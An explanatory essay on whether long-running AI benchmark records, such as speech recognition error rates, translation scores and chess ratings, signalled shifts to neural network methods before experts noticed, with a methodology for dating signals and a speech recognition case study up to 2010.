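# Did long-running AI benchmarks warn of paradigm shifts before the field noticed?

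## Benchmarks, scores and changes of method

An AI benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare successive systems. The task may be transcribing phone calls, translating newspaper articles or winning chess games. When a benchmark stays in use for ten years or more, its scores form a history of the field. Several of these histories cover a period when one family of methods replaced another. The new method was usually the neural network, a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its output fits the examples it is given.

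Could someone who watched only the scores have seen such a change coming before most experts accepted it? The answer matters because people now watch the scores of language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) for signs of the next change.

### Who keeps the long records

Different kinds of groups run the long-running benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began testing speech recognisers in the 1980s. Translation researchers have held a yearly contest at the WMT meeting since 2006, and biologists have run CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction, every two years since 1994. Hobbyists keep some of the best records. Volunteers play chess programs against each other for thousands of games and publish the ratings, and the programmer Matt Mahoney started ranking text compressors on a gigabyte of Wikipedia in 2006.

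New test material helps a benchmark last. WMT's organisers pick new texts each year, and CASP's organisers pick proteins whose structure nobody has published, so entrants can't study the answers. However, this means one year's scores can't be compared directly with the next year's. A scale with no maximum that entrants can soon reach also helps. For example, a chess program can always beat last year's champion a little more often.

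Most tests for language models are instead fixed lists of questions with a maximum score of 100%. Many are useful for only a year or two before the best models all score near the top, which researchers call saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems attainable. They examined 60 text benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old, and found nearly half saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Having experts curate the questions helped, but keeping them private made little difference.

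The "nearly half" figure depends considerably on how the formula counts questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, then turn this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the two models score 92% and 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. The formula replaces the number of questions with its square root, 100, which makes the standard error about 4 points, R about 0.5 and the index 0.78, or "high" saturation. With all 10,000 questions counted, R is about 5 and the index is practically zero. The ranking of the benchmarks is much less sensitive to this choice than the share is. When the team used the full count on their own data, the ranking barely changed, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category.

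Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant if the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the maximum score. A long flat stretch in an old benchmark's scores can therefore mean that the task is solved, or only that the current method has reached its limit. Akhtar and colleagues add that a stagnant benchmark may start to separate systems again after a change of method, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

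Flat stretches that end in a jump are fairly common. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, gathered 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, of which only about half had results from three or more dates. They used an algorithm to group 1,079 of the better-documented score curves by shape. In 460 the best score rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and levelled off, and in 241, a bit over a fifth, it hardly moved for a while and then rose sharply. Some of those 241 jumps probably came from a clever adjustment, or from one strong team taking an interest in a neglected test, rather than from a new family of methods.

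### Four scores

Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so lower is better. If someone says "please call the office before noon on Friday the tenth" and the program writes "please call the officer before noon Friday the tenth", one of the ten words is wrong and another is missing, so the word error rate is 20%.

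BLEU, for translation, measures how many word sequences a program's output shares with a human reference translation. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. Output that is shorter than the reference loses points. Suppose the reference is "she closed the door behind her" and the program writes "she closed the door after her". The four shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, which gives 0.54, or 54 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, so the output loses 46 points for one reasonable word choice. Over thousands of sentences the effects of such choices partly average out, but a method that words things differently from the human translators can still score lower than it deserves.

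The Elo rating comes from chess. It turns a difference in rating, d, into an expected result, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above about 91%. The formula uses only differences, so a rating of 3,500 on one list may not represent the same strength as 3,500 on another.

Bits per character, the score for text compression, is the size of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of characters in the original. A program that compresses a million characters into 250,000 bytes, or two million bits, scores 2 bits per character. Uncompressed English text normally takes 8.

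### Why compression measures prediction

This last score also measures how well a program predicts text, because a better predictor makes a smaller file. Likely items get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that if a program gives the next item in a text the probability p, the shortest code for that item is −log₂ p bits. An item with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. Adding up these code lengths gives the smallest file the predictor allows, and a technique called arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of that size on long texts. Anyone with the same predictor can turn the file back into the text.

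Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than turning a predictor into a compressor. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that the two are interchangeable, up to a small fixed error, if the compressor keeps its inputs in order. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe. Only the easier direction matters for reading benchmark records.

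Language models get their first and largest round of training, called pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) over enormous amounts of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, shows how to score this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average. The result is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use "log-perplexity" and "pretraining loss" for the same measurements. Only the units separate it from the compressors' score:

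bits per character = (log-perplexity ÷ 0.693) ÷ (average characters per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If a model gives each token a probability of 1/8, its log-perplexity is 2.08, which is 3 bits per token. With four characters per token, that is 0.75 bits per character.

The calculation only works on the same text, though. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposes log-perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that developers split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their numbers aren't comparable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes the first problem but not the second. Compression contests also usually count the size of the decompression program, while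 pretraining loss leaves out the size of the model, which can be enormous.

It is also unclear what a given loss means in practice. Pass cites earlier work in which language models that compress better also did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but that correlation across models doesn't show which ability appears at which loss. When OpenAI published its figures in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on that scale (reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase).

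### The shifts

A paradigm shift here means that a new family of methods replaces the dominant one in a field. An improved version of the old method doesn't count, however large the gain. The dates below are rough because these shifts take time.

| Field | Older methods | Newer methods | Rough dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Statistical models of short stretches of sound | Deep neural networks | 2009–2012 |
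| Translation | Statistics of matching phrases | Neural translation | 2014–2016 |
| Translation | Specialised neural translators | General language models | 2023–2025 |
| Chess | Hand-written rules for judging positions | Neural networks that judge positions | 2017–2020 |
| Go | Search guided by random trial games | Search guided by neural networks | 2014–2016 |
| Text compression | Blends of many small statistical predictors | Large neural language models | 2019–2023 |
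| Image recognition | Hand-designed visual features | Deep neural networks | 2012–2013 |
| Protein structure | Known templates and physical modelling | Deep neural networks | 2018–2020 |

In nearly every row of the table, the new method is some kind of neural network, so the eight cases are closer to one large shift that reached different fields at different times than to eight independent ones. Someone who had followed speech recognition in 2012 had reason to doubt that the older translation methods would last, whatever the translation scores were. The table also includes only fields where a shift happened, so it can't be used to estimate how often a promising signal was not followed by one.

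### Two expectations

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, have given well-known but different accounts of how much warning to expect. Both were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Speech recognition and chess are much narrower problems, so their histories can only partly test either account.

Yudkowsky expects no signal of approaching AGI that experts would agree on in advance. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but an alarm works because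 everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects many signs of AGI, all of them open to dispute. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he helped to build the first aeroplane. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. There were signs in both cases, but people at the time didn't know which signs mattered. Yudkowsky adds that most experts judge how close a breakthrough is from average knowledge of their field and from how hard the work feels with current tools, while the breakthrough depends on whoever knows most.

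Yudkowsky also describes asking a conference panel of prominent researchers, most of whom thought AGI very distant, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named Winograd schemas, a test in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores stood at 50 to 60%, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90%. A few months later there was an unexpected advance, but scores stayed below 80%, so the forecast had not been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote. This anecdote is weak evidence, and Wright and Fermi are two hand-picked cases with no score tracked over time.

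Christiano expects a slightly weaker version of any major capability to come first. His 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that a weaker version of a technology is easier to build, and if it is useful, someone will build it as soon as they can. People who work directly on making a technology useful should therefore get fairly steady gains in usefulness. Humans did overtake chimpanzees abruptly, but Christiano thinks this happened because evolution was not selecting for the abilities that made the difference. When he and Yudkowsky argued over the essay in 2021, Christiano applied the idea to Go. He would plot Elo ratings against time or research spending, expect the trend to continue roughly, and, if there were several trend lines, work out where they cross. This is close to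 a procedure for spotting a paradigm shift in which a new method starts below the old one and improves faster. He isn't certain of the general view, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky replied that an early version of a technology need not produce a smaller, earlier rise in the score. He said AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones but grows if each produces 1.001. He added that people can always find some forerunner afterwards and call the result gradual. Christiano thought increased spending would explain much of the change in Go, as the field went from single programmers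 to a large team at DeepMind, and he does expect faster gains in areas where people have spent little.

It seems fair to hold Christiano to the stricter version, in which the weaker system must appear on the benchmark, with a score, some time before the strong one. A new method that went straight from no entries to first place would count against him. Yudkowsky's view is harder to disprove, because he already grants that the signs look obvious in hindsight. It would count against him if a field's experts had agreed beforehand on what the sign would be and recognised it when it came. Both could be right about the same field if the weaker system was in the rankings for years while the experts argued about what it meant.

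## How to test whether a benchmark gave warning

As Yudkowsky pointed out, people can always find a forerunner afterwards. A fair test therefore settles as much as possible before anyone looks at the scores. It has five steps:

1. Choose the benchmark before looking at its curve.
2. Rebuild the record, using only results that were public at each date.
3. Date the first signal, which is the earliest public result on the benchmark from which a reader could have inferred the coming shift.
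4. Date the notice, which is the point by which reviews, surveys or most contest entries treat the new method as the leading one.
5. Subtract the date of the first signal from the date of notice to get the lead time. A negative lead time means that the experts noticed before the benchmark showed anything.

The choice of benchmark matters because any technology can be measured in many ways. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, lists eight measures for the cotton gin, from the cotton it can clean per minute in perfect conditions to the number of workers it injures. A new gin might suddenly raise one of these and hardly change the others. For AI, a sensible rule is to use the public benchmark that had run longest in the field before the shift, whatever its curve looks like.

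The rebuilt record should leave out anything a reader at the time didn't have, such as unpublished results or scores that were later recalculated for old systems with a better metric. If AI Impacts knows only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, it records the advance under 2015. A plateau should likewise be dated from when it had lasted long enough to notice. One that began in 2002 would have looked like a single slow year in 2003 and might not have stood out until 2006.

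Both dates are usually uncertain, so the lead time is a range. If the signal came in June 2011 and the field noticed between June 2013 and June 2015, the lead time is two to four years.

### Five possible signals

An old method can plateau before the new one exists. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers, many of whom described a cycle. After a key paper, people apply its method to every task within reach. Then the easy gains run out, fewer papers report big improvements, and researchers start looking for something different, which often leads to the next breakthrough. But a plateau doesn't show which method will come next, or when. It may only mean that the benchmark is saturated or that the strong teams have left. A plateau can also last a very long time. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*,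 notes that after the tallest Egyptian pyramid, nobody built anything higher for nearly four thousand years.

A new method may also win a smaller or easier version of the task first, much as aeroplanes did before they crossed the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909, but its range was far too short for the crossing. Planes then improved for years without affecting the Atlantic record. When their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so in 1919, they made the trip about four times as fast as the best liner. Speeds over short distances had given a warning that the Atlantic record didn't. This signal can mislead, because many methods do well on small problems and then fail on large ones. It is also easy in hindsight to pick a small problem on which the eventual winner happened to do well.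 The smaller version should therefore be one that researchers already treated as a step towards the full task, such as Go on a small board.

When a new method climbs from low ranks, Christiano suggested working out where its trend line will cross the old method's. Suppose the old method scores 80 and gains 0.5 points a year, while the new one scores 60 and gains 4. The gap of 20 points shrinks by 3.5 a year, so the lines cross in just under six years. Grace thinks this kind of reasoning could have predicted the intercontinental missile, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and an unpowered projectile can only cross an ocean if it travels much faster than any plane of the 1950s. The main problem is that new methods often slow down too, and then the lines never cross. The test also works only if somebody enters the new method and the record keeps entries that lost. Some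 researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that funders had neglected ideas that didn't immediately do well in evaluations, and blamed this for the decline of neural networks until 2011. If they are right, benchmarks helped delay the shift to neural networks that they later recorded.

A steeper slope is better evidence of lasting change than one good result. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any of them worked rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year until the mid-1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year after the discovery of a new family of copper-based materials. But it takes several results to tell a steeper slope from noise, and extra money or faster computers can also steepen the old method's curve. In work on language models, *A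 Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a simple detector of accelerations often raised false alarms on artificial data. Better statistical tests belong in a discussion of the capability trends of 2025 and 2026.

A jump is the easiest signal to see, and it may be a sign of more to come. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she made the count quickly and says it needs checking. But when a new method causes a jump in the best score on a benchmark, that method is already in first place, so the jump may give little lead time. Some jumps also lead nowhere. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

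*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) concludes that no known results show statistically reliable jumps in performance, on the grounds that each field of technology keeps improving exponentially over long periods. Grace's examples conflict with this less than they seem to. Ships and planes each improved fairly steadily, and the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because planes overtook ships. If most jumps are like this, it is better to plot each method separately than to follow only the best score.

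### Measuring a jump in years

A six-point gain might be a normal year's progress on one benchmark and a decade's on another, so AI Impacts expresses each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate and calls the result a discontinuity. For each new record, its researchers decide which stretch of earlier results forms a single trend. They divide the new gain by the average yearly progress over that stretch, then subtract the number of years since the last record.

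Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 0.5 points a year for ten years, from 60 to 65. A year later, a new system scores 71. The jump is 6 points, which equals 12 years of progress at the earlier rate. One year has passed, so the discontinuity is 11 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. If the benchmark had been gaining 3 points a year, the same jump would have equaled two years of progress, and the discontinuity would have been one year.

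Now suppose the score stays at 65 for twelve years and then jumps to 71. The discontinuity is zero, because the old rate would have produced the same 6 points in that time. The measure therefore does not detect a sudden recovery from a plateau, even though a new method could easily cause one.

The result also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts normally assumes linear or exponential progress, and on an exponential trend the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early. But warship sizes in that period were closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a particular date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Because of problems like this, a researcher also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough to tell that the new point really departed from it. If so, AI Impacts calls the discontinuity robust.

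AI Impacts normally waits for two jumps in a row before declaring a faster pace. In a contest held every two years, such as CASP, that means waiting at least two years after the first jump.

Grace's report covers 37 trends according to its opening and 38 according to its summary. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile, caused a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend. Another five caused moderate, robust discontinuities. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of AI Impacts' best guess at the trend, but the trend was too unclear for this to be very surprising.

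Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither jumped more than ten years ahead of its earlier course. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the ImageNet image recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, which was based on only two years of earlier results. Image recognition still switched to neural networks, so a search for ten-year jumps would have missed one of the best-known shifts in AI.

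### Why these results are not base rates

AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. The group had offered the public a bounty for examples of sudden progress and collected around ninety suggestions. It then mostly investigated those that looked promising and had usable data, so the 32% isn't the chance that a typical technology has such a discontinuity. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends have discontinuities.

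Nuño Sempere, who had earlier searched for discontinuities himself, tried a less selective approach in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the 50 (24%) as having a big discontinuity, and guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%. This sample is fairer, but the judgements are rougher because Sempere relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own sense of what counted. The list probably also favours technologies that turned out to matter.

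The frequency of discontinuities also varies greatly with the kind of measure. AI Impacts separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well it does its main job. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.3 for the six performance measures. Benchmark scores are usually more like performance measures, so they may jump less often than AI Impacts' overall figures suggest, although six trends is a very small sample.

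In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind uses AI Impacts' search as evidence that large jumps are rare in areas where many people work hard on progress. It argues that such work splits into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one seldom changes overall progress much. But it accepts that a large enough paradigm shift could create a new set of problems with a different rate of progress. Its argument for steady progress is therefore weakest for such shifts, which are the events a test of benchmark warnings is meant to catch.

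### Finding out what experts believed

Contest entries are easier to date than other evidence. A researcher can count how many entrants used each method each year and find the first year in which most of them used the new one. Entrants spend months on their systems, so their choice of method is probably stronger evidence than a casual opinion. But they may switch sooner than the rest of their field.

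Review articles cover more of the field but come late. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, wrote that neural translation had largely replaced statistical translation, and recommended four other overviews, three of them from 2017. A review shows that experts had noticed the shift by the time it came out, but they may have noticed well before. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points to an earlier sign, a 2014 best paper award at the ACL, a leading conference on language technology. It describes the award as a turning point in the establishment's attitude to neural networks. But only a few people choose the winner, and they can welcome a method without thinking it is the best available. Reviews and contest entries should therefore count for more than awards when the dates disagree.

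Counting papers helps to fill the gaps. Gururaja and colleagues checked their interviewees' memories by plotting the share of each year's NLP papers that cited a particular work or used a particular term. Pramanick (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, found that tasks and methods are the main drivers of NLP research and that metrics have little influence, so method names are probably better terms to count than metric names.

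A field can be wrong about its own opinions, so it helps to survey experts directly. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 active language researchers from May and June 2022. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, but on average they expected 47% to agree. Someone who judged opinion from talks and social media would have greatly overestimated support for scaling. The respondents were about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were overrepresented. The statement about scaling was also extreme. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.

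Few surveys repeat a question often enough to date a change in opinion. One series asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that they gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. Opinion clearly changed between the last two surveys, but we can't tell from these figures whether it also changed and changed back between 2016 and 2022. The surveys also asked about AI in general, while dating when a field noticed a paradigm shift requires opinions about one method in that field.

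Published predictions have exact dates, but each shows only what one person thought. Google DeepMind cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which the experts contradicted each other and their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. With that much disagreement, a researcher could find an expert who "noticed" a shift in almost any year. Predictions can therefore support an estimate of when the field noticed, but the estimate shouldn't be based on them.

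### Hindsight and selection

Anyone who now dates a benchmark's first warning of a shift already knows that the shift happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which people read about events and some were told an outcome. Those told an outcome judged it more likely, whether or not it was true, and changed their view of which facts were relevant. Most didn't realise this, and they overestimated what they would have known without being told. The evidence is mixed, however. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication, which included a study with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

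Hindsight changes which facts seem relevant, and this is probably the most serious problem for dating a signal. A sixth-place entry looks unremarkable until the reader learns that its method later became dominant. One precaution is to define the signal as a rule, such as "a new kind of method rises from the bottom half to the top three within three years", and apply it to every method in every year, including methods that are now forgotten.

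Hindsight can affect the choice of score, too. Some sudden gains by language models look smooth under a different scoring rule, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that researchers may pick the smoother rule only after they have seen the jump. A commenter on Sempere's post made a related objection that calling a change gradual afterwards is not much use if a few specialists watched a number rise without knowing why it mattered. This seems right, so whether a signal was in the record is a separate question from whether anyone could have recognised it. The best evidence that someone could have is a text from before the date of notice in which someone drew the right conclusion from the scores.

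Looking only at fields where a shift happened causes a different error. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population in constant conditions, with nothing pushing it towards collapse, and picked out 266 runs in which it died out by chance. Two popular warning signs, larger swings in population size and a closer resemblance between successive values, tended to strengthen more before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would have thought the signs had detected a coming collapse, even though these populations had been likely to recover. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) add that some kinds of system always show such signs but never have a sudden transition.

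### Hits, misses and false alarms

A full test would include every long-running benchmark, even those on which the old method still leads. It would use the same rule to decide what counts as a warning on each benchmark, and it would fix in advance how long to wait for a shift, perhaps ten years. Without a time limit, no warning could be counted as a false alarm, because a shift might still come.

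Suppose there are 100 benchmarks, and 10 of them go through a paradigm shift or a lasting change of pace. The signal appears in time on 8 of those 10, but also on 18 of the other 90, so only 8 of the 26 signals, or 31%, are right. Fields with a known shift, such as speech recognition and translation, can supply only the hits and misses. The false alarms and correct negatives have to come from benchmarks where nothing happened, and from methods that rose for a while and then stopped.

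| | Shift or lasting change of pace followed | Neither followed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal appeared in time | Hit: 8 | False alarm: 18 |
| No signal in time | Miss: 2 | Correctly quiet: 72 |

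## Speech recognition: flat error rates before neural networks

Speech recognition has one of the longest official records in AI, but no single task spans it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was still testing recognisers in 2009. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a chart covering 1988 to 2003, begins with people reading sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later tasks used newspaper articles, spoken questions about flights, news broadcasts and phone conversations. Researchers tended to move on to a harder task when recognisers got good at one, so the record consists of many short error-rate curves.

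Phone conversations were especially hard because people hesitate, correct themselves and leave sentences unfinished. In the best-known recordings, called Switchboard, pairs of strangers discuss a set topic. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007) dates the telephone series to 1997–2001. A broader series then took it over, and NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists the last test of telephone speech in October 2004. From 2005 to 2009, NIST tested only meetings, so there was no official telephone test in the five years before deep neural networks appeared.

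### Error rates up to 2004

Error rates on phone calls fell fairly quickly while NIST was measuring them. In March 2000, NIST (2000) scored systems from five research groups on about 43,000 words of conversation. The best single system, from Cambridge University, had a word error rate of 25.4%, and the worst had 49.1%. A system that the company Dragon had built in 1998 had an error rate of 30.0% on the same calls. News broadcasts were easier. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported that the lowest error rate had fallen from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year, although each year's test used new recordings.

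The clearest evidence comes from teams that ran a new system on an old test. The best system in NIST's 2003 telephone test got 20.4% of the words wrong. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that, a year later, got 16.1% wrong on the same calls. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports a drop from 17.5% to 13.5% on another fixed set of calls, with a new system that ran more than 20 times as fast as the old one.

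Both teams kept the old method but improved the training and used far more speech, over 2,000 hours each. When Prasad and colleagues added about 1,900 hours of newly transcribed calls to one of their systems and nearly doubled the size of its model of speech sounds, its error rate on the 2003 test fell from 24.6% to 21.5%. Adding only the transcripts, with the old model of speech sounds, lowered it to 23.3%. Error rates had therefore not plateaued when the telephone tests stopped.

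### What the deep network replaced

The old method combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures. A typical recogniser worked roughly like this:

1. It cut the recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and turned each window into a few dozen numbers that described the sound.
2. It treated each phone (a basic speech sound, such as "t" or "ee") as a sequence of three states, roughly the beginning, middle and end. A hidden Markov model gave the probability of moving from one state to the next. The states are "hidden" because the program only has the sound and must infer them.
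3. For each state, a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, measured how well the window's numbers fitted that state.
4. A search program combined these measurements with a language model, which rated how likely different word sequences were, and picked the best sentence.

The hidden Markov model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. It also assumes that, once you know the state, each window of sound is independent of its neighbours. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton call these assumptions unrealistic in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, but the assumptions made it practical to train on large amounts of speech.

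The bell curves had a different weakness, which is that they describe some patterns inefficiently. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) give the example of points that lie close to the surface of a sphere. The right kind of model can describe these points with only a few numbers, such as the centre and the radius, but a Gaussian mixture needs a great many bell curves. The researchers think speech is similar, because a speaker makes all those sounds by varying a fairly small number of things. A Gaussian mixture also treats each window as the product of a single bell curve, so it can't efficiently represent two things happening at once.

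The deep network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures, in step 3, while the hidden Markov model and the search remained. The network took several neighbouring windows as input, often 11, and gave the probability of each state for the middle window.

The search requires a score for how well the sound fits each state, but the network's probabilities also reflect how common each state is, so the system divides each probability by the state's frequency in the training speech. Suppose the network gives a window a 60% chance of being silence and a 20% chance of being the start of a "t". If silence makes up 30% of the training speech and the start of a "t" only 2%, the scores are 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and 0.2 ÷ 0.02 = 10. The sound therefore fits the "t" better, even though silence is more probable overall.

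Because the rest of the recogniser stayed the same, researchers could keep decades of earlier work. They could also swap one part and measure how that change alone affected the error rate.

### TIMIT, December 2009

The first good results came on TIMIT, a small set of recordings of Americans reading sentences. Researchers train on 462 speakers and usually test on 192 sentences from 24 others. They measure the phone error rate, which works like word error rate but counts speech sounds instead of words.

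Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, presented their network at a workshop in December 2009. Researchers had built neural recognisers in the 1990s, but those usually had one hidden layer (a layer of units between the input and the output) and were never serious rivals to Gaussian mixtures. The Toronto team's best network had four hidden layers of 2,048 units and a fifth of 128. The team first trained the layers one at a time to model patterns in the sound, without labels showing which phones were spoken, and then trained the whole network to recognise the phones. Adding a second hidden layer helped a lot, but layers after the fourth brought little further gain on the test.

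The resulting phone error rate was 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier method in their comparison. In 2010, Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reached 20.5% in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* by adding a better first stage that learned features of the sound.

| Method | Phone error rate on TIMIT |
|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, ordinary version | 27.3% |
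| Recurrent neural network, an earlier design | 26.1% |
| Best earlier result in the Toronto comparison, from a mix of classifiers | 24.4% |
| Deep network, 2009 | 23.0% |
| Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, highly tuned | 21.7% |
| Deep network with learned sound features, 2010 | 20.5% |

The highly tuned version of the old method makes the 2009 result look much less decisive. Hinton and colleagues say that another team improved on TIMIT by a similar amount at about the same time, using techniques from large recognisers of the old kind. A reader in early 2010 could reasonably have concluded that people had neglected TIMIT and that any strong team could now beat the record. The 2010 result makes this explanation harder to believe, because it also beat the tuned system.

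Someone determined to find an early warning could go back even further, to 2006. Mohamed and colleagues mention in a footnote that a system from that year, built from a hierarchy of neural networks, scored 21.48% on the full TIMIT test. It used different definitions of the phones, so the number isn't comparable with theirs, and I doubt many readers in 2006 saw it as a sign that neural networks would replace Gaussian mixtures.

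### What people believed in 2010

Most specialists still relied on the hidden Markov model, which the speech researchers Steven Wegmann and Larry Gillick called the consensus choice in early 2010. In May 2009, seven months before the TIMIT result, Baker, Deng and colleagues reviewed the field and reported that running several algorithms together had recently proved fruitful. Li Deng of Microsoft was soon working on deep networks himself.

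Some outsiders thought speech recognition had stopped improving. Robert Fortner's *Rest in Peas* (May 2010) argued that accuracy had "flat-lined" in 2001 at about 80%, while people could reach 98%. He wrote that more data and computing power had made no difference, that DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and that NIST had stopped testing conversational speech with little notice from anyone. People had expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence, but Fortner thought computers would need artificial intelligence first. The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated the argument in the Coding Horror post *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, which also includes a counterexample. A poem that dictation software had mangled in 2004 came out with only two wrong words in 2008, after five minutes of training on the speaker's voice.

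Mark Bahner, a reader commenting on an Econlib (2010) post about the essay, pointed out that the Switchboard curve in the NIST chart Fortner used ended in 2002, so its last points could hardly show a lasting plateau. Another curve for conversational speech continued to 2004 and was still improving. Bahner was right about this, and the IBM and BBN/LIMSI results also contradict Fortner's claim that more data didn't help. Fortner did cite a later check, made in 2006 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, that he says found no change. But after 2004 there was no official telephone score that could have settled the matter.

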